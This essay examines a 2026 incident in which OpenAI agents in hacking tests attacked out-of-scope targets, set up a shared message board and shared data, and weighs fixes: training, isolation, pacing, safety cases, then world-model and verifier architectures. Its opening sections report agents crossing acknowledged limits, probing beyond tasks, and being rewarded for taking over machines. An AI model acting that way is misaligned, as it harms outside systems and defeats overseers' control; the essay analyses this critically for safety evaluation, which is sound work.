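The most direct comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release in a fully simulated environment, without OpenAI's hacking filters. TNW reported that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

This shows that the newer model was more dangerous under those conditions, but it doesn't show that Astra was more willing to break the rules. An attack counts as completed only if the model tries it and succeeds, so

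P(completed) = P(attempted) × P(success if attempted)

If both models had attempted the attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% for Astra and 16% for Sol would also produce these results. Astra would then be more skilled than Sol but no less obedient. The right fix depends on whether the gap comes from skill or disobedience, though the victim of a real attack would suffer the same damage either way.

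OpenAI's data provide some evidence about agents' willingness to act outside their authority. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the message board, so extra computation at the time of use sometimes made the problem worse. Training sometimes made it worse too. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

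The internal model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for 95% of the attackers. This suggests that how OpenAI trained a model mattered more than its size. The evidence is limited, because that share depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

A model's harness and instructions made the largest measured difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's products could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. But if a rate fell from 30% to 0.3%, about 60 agents in a batch of 20,000 would still compromise outside systems. Even a few could matter, since in July a single agent started the message board that hundreds of others used.

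These measurements suggest that disobedience is more harmful when models are more capable, but that its frequency depends largely on training and safeguards. More capable models could also become better at recognizing and respecting limits if developers rewarded that, though OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded the opposite.

### Training, isolation or pace

OpenAI blames how it trained the agents and its failure to use its normal safeguards in these tests. One training task required an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was also rewarded. Rewards like these could teach a model to treat limits as obstacles.

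This explanation fits the rise in probing during training. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because the company can correct its training without giving up the technology. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The plan's success will depend mainly on whether these agents also stop in situations unlike those in training.

Yann LeCun argued instead, in Fortune in autumn 2026, that the agents had done as they were asked and that the fault was poor isolation. OpenAI's findings support him on isolation, since the agents could reach one another and the internet through a shared internal service. Without such a route, an agent couldn't have reached Hugging Face.

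LeCun's claim that the agents did as they were asked is harder to defend. OpenAI asked them to hack only particular targets by a particular method, and the agents acknowledged these limits in their reasoning. The claim is easier to defend if "asked" refers to what training rewarded, but then his diagnosis is close to OpenAI's. Isolation also can't be the whole answer for useful agents, because a system that issues refunds or renews prescriptions needs access to the outside world. Isolation is hard even in a laboratory, as the September 20 incident shows. It happened two months after the breach, while OpenAI was strengthening its controls. LeCun's longer-term answer is a design with built-in limits.

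Dario Amodei's remedy is more time. His September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. Slowing down complements better training and isolation, because both take time to develop and test. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it paused its own training. But a pause by itself doesn't make an agent more obedient, so its value depends on what developers do with the time and what they must show before they continue.

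### What a safety case would have to prove

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases to provide that proof. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them, and Bloomfield and Rushby come from that engineering tradition. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, not just that nobody has found a danger yet.

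A developer could argue that a powerful agent cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted to stay within its limits. The July breach illustrates what the developer would need to show to support each argument.

Developers can no longer plausibly claim that agents like these are unable to cause harm, unless the agents have no access to anything that matters. A developer that relied on safeguards would have to test them against agents actively trying to escape, including agents that share their discoveries, and show that people respond to alerts. OpenAI's safeguards would have failed the second requirement on June 27, when the alert worked but the run continued.

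Trust in the agent itself is the hardest of these to establish. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks its limits in no more than one run in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent runs without a violation. The agents in July weren't independent, because one agent's message changed what hundreds of others did. Even 30,000 such runs by separate agents would therefore be weak evidence of how the same agents would behave once they could communicate. The runs would also have to include impossible tasks, long time limits and pressure from other agents, and the records would have to be kept where the agents couldn't access them.

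Someone other than the developer would need to check the safety case and have the power to reject it. In the outside investigation of the July breach, OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information from the published report, and a regulator could hardly accept a safety case reviewed on those terms.

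## JEPA and other proposed architectures

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had limits set in their instructions, and some acknowledged those limits before crossing them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes a system in which the limits are part of the calculation that selects every action. AMI Labs is now building on this design.

### How LeCun's design chooses an action

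A perception module turns images or other sensor data into a representation, a list of numbers that describes the current state of the world. The world model predicts how an imagined action or sequence of actions would change this representation. A cost module then scores the predicted states, with higher numbers for worse results. Part of the cost is fixed by the designers, and part comes from a trained "critic" that estimates future costs.

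A planner, which LeCun calls the actor, searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. The system typically carries out only the first step or so, observes the result and plans again. The design also has a short-term memory and a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules to the task.

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives a simple version of the planner's rule for a single action:

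a* = argmin_a ‖g(f(x₀), a) − f(x_g)‖²

Here f is the perception module, g is the world model, x₀ is the current image and x_g is an image of the goal. The planner picks the action whose predicted result has the representation closest to that of the goal.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

LeCun proposes training the perception module and world model with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA ("embedding" is another word for representation). JEPA training shows the network part of an input, such as the start of a video, and has it predict the representation of another part. The loss is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, whereas the loss in next-token training depends on exact wording. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that the network never has to reconstruct the input. It can so ignore details that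 nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

With this method, a network that gives every input the same representation makes perfect predictions but has learned nothing. LeJEPA, a version from 2025, prevents this by requiring the representations to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that is equally wide in every direction.

### Are built-in limits enough?

In Paris in February 2025, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" instead of by fine-tuning, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports. A developer who trains an LLM to respect limits has to hope that the training carries over to new situations. In LeCun's design, an engineer can add a very large penalty to any plan predicted to cross a limit. The planner applies this rule to every plan it considers, and the engineer can change the rule without retraining the world model.

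The July agents had no such mechanism. An explicit prediction also helps people detect errors. Alaswad and colleagues point out that a system can compare the state it predicted with the one it observes, so an operator could have it stop when the two differ too much.

But a planner is only as safe as its predictions and its cost function, and searching for the lowest-cost plan can magnify small errors in either. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans that break a rule, and its world model predicts the violation in 990 of them but misses it in the other ten. If breaking the rule makes the task easier, those ten will probably be assigned a lower cost than any plan that follows it, so the planner will choose one of them. A world model that recognizes 99% of violations could therefore still lead the planner to break the rule every time.

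Some limits are also hard to express as a cost function. An engineer can easily write a formula that keeps a robot arm out of an area. It is much harder to write one for "do not enter a computer without the owner's permission", because someone has to find out how the network represents permission, if it does at all. A developer could train a classifier to recognize permission, but this again relies on training to cover new situations. LeCun's claim is therefore more convincing for physical limits that sensors can measure than for the kind of limit that OpenAI's agents broke.

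LeCun also makes a more modest argument that nobody can ensure a system acts safely if the system can't predict the consequences of its actions. He repeated this argument in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. Prediction may well be necessary for safety, but the argument doesn't show that it is sufficient.

### JEPA on robots and in simulations

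The best-known test on real robots used V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Meta trained it on over a million hours of video, then used about 62 hours of robot data to train a version that predicts the effects of actions. Given an image of the goal, this version controlled robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. It completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks, according to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026).

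Learning to act from so little robot data is impressive. However, the model's own developers ran the tests in controlled laboratories. The planner minimized only the distance to the goal image, so the experiment also didn't test whether built-in limits work.

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU* reports that it succeeded at 86% to 96% of simulated tasks such as pushing a block into place, and planned in about one second where an earlier system took 47. But according to *楊立昆對了？*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, it plans only about five steps ahead and has not run on a real robot.

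LeCun's argument about accumulating errors also applies to world models. Each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so errors build up and often limit these models to short plans. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. In October 2026, LeCun and colleagues proposed H-JEPA, in which a higher-level model predicts further ahead and a lower-level model uses those predictions as subgoals. This shortens the chain of predictions at each level.

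Two May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle clarify what JEPA can and can't do. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) is a shared set of tests for world models. On its block-pushing task, one model succeeded about 50.8% of the time. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), that rate fell to about 12% when the researchers changed the color of the simulated agent, and to about 6% when they changed the background color. Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed, so a low error is weak evidence that a planner is safe.

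The other preprint, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), is mainly theoretical. It proves that LeJEPA can recover the variables that describe a world, such as positions and angles, up to a rotation. The proof requires these variables to be independent and Gaussian, and to change in a simple random way. In a wide class of worlds, no distribution other than the Gaussian gives this guarantee.

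They tested this on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles at random, R² (the share of variation that a linear formula explains) reached 0.95. When the images came from an arm pursuing goals, R² for predicting the representation from the true angles never exceeded 0.5. The best of these representations still predicted the two angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78, so it contained much of the right information in a distorted form.

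As with the taxi networks, the variety of the training data mattered a lot, and training on records of goal-directed behavior worked less well than training on records of random behavior. A new architecture therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of learning from records of competent work.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that a planner using a perfectly recovered representation would choose the same plan as one using the true variables. The proof assumes that the planner knows how actions change the state and that the cost function treats all directions in the representation alike. A rule such as "keep the dose below 5 mg" concerns one variable, so the theorem doesn't cover it unless someone identifies the direction that corresponds to the dose.

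The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, although they assumed some standard results. Nobody had independently replicated the experimental figures in either preprint when Tech Times reported on them at the end of May.

A November 18 preprint by Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku addresses counterfactuals, Pearl's third level. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes the preprint's example of a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. The researchers prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't determine by itself where the boat would have gone on another heading in the same current, however much data it has. They address this by combining the observed result with the model's predictions for other actions. In the simplest case, if the boat ended up 20 meters east of its predicted position, they would shift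 the prediction for the other heading 20 meters east. In four simulators, the method raised R² from 38–46% to 86–96%. It works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions, and the work has not been peer-reviewed.

### A small text JEPA against large language models

On October 29, LeCun and Balestriero published a direct comparison with LLMs. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) summarized their claim as saying that a small model trained on good data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size, but the experiment measured something narrower than that.

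In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) compared text models with DINOv2, a model trained only on images. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten others that DINOv2 represented most similarly, then counted how many of those images' captions were also among the ten closest to the original image's caption in the text model. Their text JEPA, with 109 million parameters, shared an average of 1.84 neighbors out of ten with DINOv2, compared with 1.54 for Qwen2.5-72B and 1.51 for Llama-3-70B.

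Balestriero and LeCun also trained a next-token model of the same size on the same texts. It is the more informative comparison, and it shared only 1.11. They attribute the difference to what each method treats as related. Their JEPA learned to give similar representations to different descriptions of one image, which have little in common except the scene. Next-token prediction relates the start of a document to its continuation, and those two parts share an author's style and wording as well as a subject.

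This is evidence that the training method matters and that size can be an inefficient substitute. But training the JEPA required knowing which texts described the same image, and an image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each image. In a smaller test without texts from such a model, the number of shared neighbors fell from 1.07 to 0.60. The researchers ran the experiments themselves and adjusted the training settings only for their preferred method.

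The test also didn't involve decisions. The text JEPA produces representations and can't by itself recommend a treatment or write a program. The theory doesn't cover world models that predict the effects of actions. The LLMs in the comparison date from 2024.

AMI Labs has yet to turn this research into a product. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected to need about a year to develop something usable in real products, starting with healthcare, robotics and industrial automation. In June it had no product and about a dozen staff, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and in October The Korea Times described it as still developing its models. The year LeBrun expected to need isn't over, but so far there is no evidence of how a JEPA system would handle patient care or any other high-stakes decisions.

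### A child's eyes and a chatbot's text

LeCun often argues that text contains too little data about the world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he made this case in Paris in July by comparing a small child with the biggest chatbots. The usual version of his calculation starts with 20 to 30 trillion tokens of training text. At about three bytes per token, that is 6 to 9 × 10¹³ bytes, or roughly 10¹⁴. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 MB per second:

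16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The two amounts are therefore about the same, although the child is only four years old and a person would need many lifetimes to read the text.

The main objection is that bytes do not measure information. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 GB by this calculation but learns almost nothing new after the first second. Text is much less repetitive. LeCun replies that a system needs repetition to learn from raw data, because it can't predict anything from data without regularities. This is a good point about learning, but it means we can't use the byte count to determine which source a system can learn more from.

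Children who are blind from birth learn about objects, people and causes without visual data. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet few people would say it understands the world as well as a child does. A child also chooses what to look at and touch, which passive video doesn't allow. The facts relevant to a high-stakes decision may not be visible. For example, watching the world would not teach a system which two drugs are dangerous together, whereas text often states this directly.

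### LeCun's predictions about LLMs

In a January 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" couldn't learn from text alone that pushing a table also moves an object on it. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. His prediction was wrong as stated, though one correct answer proves little about a model's understanding because the example was well known by then. The growth in METR's time horizons is also evidence against his argument that accumulating errors rule out long tasks.

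At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. That prediction runs to 2030, but developers have since built agents for programming, research and medicine around LLMs. In April 2026, he complained that almost no agentic system could predict the results of its actions. This was reasonable at the time, but by September GPT-6 Astra could predict the results of its actions in ARC-AGI-3's games.

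LeCun's broadest claim, from May 2025, is that "just scaling up LLMs" won't produce human-level AI. Nothing has refuted this, but it is hard to test because developers no longer rely on scaling alone. If tools, memory and reinforcement learning count as more than scaling, even a highly capable LLM agent that uses them wouldn't prove him wrong.

LeCun's predictions about AI have been more accurate for the physical world. In October he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can without training, and that no car can drive itself in all conditions. He also granted that current systems excel at programming and mathematics, which he said was because sequences in those fields are predictable. His argument doesn't settle whether language models can be trusted with the many serious decisions that people make mainly from text and records, such as whether to renew a prescription.

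### LLM-Modulo: a model proposes and a program checks

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati agrees that LLMs can't plan reliably but would keep them as a source of ideas. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues propose a loop in which an LLM suggests a plan and external critics check it. If a critic finds an error, such as a step that is impossible at that point, the system adds a description of the error to the prompt and the LLM tries again. The system releases a plan only when every critic responsible for correctness has accepted it.

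An accepted plan is therefore correct according to the critics' rules, however unreliable the LLM is. The system may still fail to find a plan, and the rules may not match the real world.

The evidence comes mainly from planning puzzles. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of problems that involved stacking blocks. With a verifier and up to 15 rounds of feedback, it solved 82% of them and 70% of problems about delivering packages. When the researchers disguised the block problems with unrelated words, GPT-4 with the verifier solved only about 10%. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, would have solved nearly every ordinary block problem, so GPT-4 must have failed repeatedly on some of them. Kambhampati's group later found that a reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of ordinary block problems and 52.8% of disguised ones without a verifier, so training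 had reduced the need for a verifier but not eliminated it.

Alaswad and colleagues went further and replaced the LLM as the player. They turned the written rules of a new game into a simulator and trained other agents inside it. These agents won about 79% of games, compared with 11% for LLMs that worked only from text. The comparison is uneven because the agents had trained on the game, but the result shows that text can contain enough information to build an explicit world model.

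LLM-Modulo supplements the LLM with checkers. Its closest counterpart in consequential decisions is Doctronic's system in Utah, which uses database checks. The main weakness of both is that a checker can't detect a condition missing from its data.

### Scientist AI: predictions without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues proposed a Scientist AI, which would answer questions but not choose actions. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data and assigns each a probability. Another part uses those theories to answer questions such as "How likely is this action to cause harm?" The system is meant to have no preference about what happens after it answers.

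It would consider several theories instead of relying on the likeliest one:

P(harm | action) = Σ_i P(theory i | data) × P(harm | action, theory i)

Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies that a drug is harmless, and another has a 10% probability and implies a 50% chance of serious harm. The system would report a 5% risk. If the limit were 1%, it would block the drug, whereas a system that used only the most likely theory would approve it.

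This addresses the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in agents, but it works only if the system's theories include the right one. If both theories in the example leave out an interaction with another medicine, averaging them won't reveal it. Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities of all possible theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and its errors might be worst in unfamiliar cases.

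A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that has them. Someone could ask it which of 1,000 actions is most likely to achieve a goal, then have a program carry out that action. This setup is close to LeCun's planner, so the safety of Scientist AI depends partly on who uses it and how.

Bengio suggests that such a system could advise scientists, so that a person using a predictor would replace an autonomous agent. He also suggests adding it to an LLM agent as a guardrail that blocks risky actions. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't include a trial on a high-stakes decision. In Utah or in OpenAI's tests, the guardrail would also need to count acting without permission as harm.

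### Learning after deployment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that data from people will increasingly limit progress. They think agents should learn mainly from what happens when they act, and keep learning for months or years. An agent's rewards would come from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or sleep, and not only from a person's opinion of its answers. The agent would also learn a world model to predict how its actions affect those results.

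Their main recent example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024, it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a program can check every step of a formal proof, and a failed attempt harms nobody. So although AlphaProof is strong evidence that systems can learn beyond human examples, it is only weak evidence that they could safely learn by trial and error on patients.

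AlphaProof also builds on a pre-trained language model, so learning from experience can supplement an LLM. Such learning could in principle replace the LLM, and Sutton doubts that LLMs are the right place to start. A harness that saves notes, as in ARC-AGI-3, already lets agents use past experience without changing the network.

Silver and Sutton argue that continued learning could make agents safer, because an agent could detect that people are unhappy with its behavior and adjust. They suggest letting user feedback change which measurements count as rewards. They also admit that agents acting for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene. Measurable rewards can also reinforce unwanted behavior, as when OpenAI's training rewarded an agent for taking over a machine to change the time on a post.

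Continued learning would also make a system much harder to approve. To be confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, a hospital would need to see about 3,000 decisions without an error, all from the same version of the system. If the hospital handles 500 cases a week and the network changes every week, the hospital will never collect enough evidence about any one version. It could test each update before use and keep the approved version fixed in the meantime, but then the agent would no longer be learning continuously.
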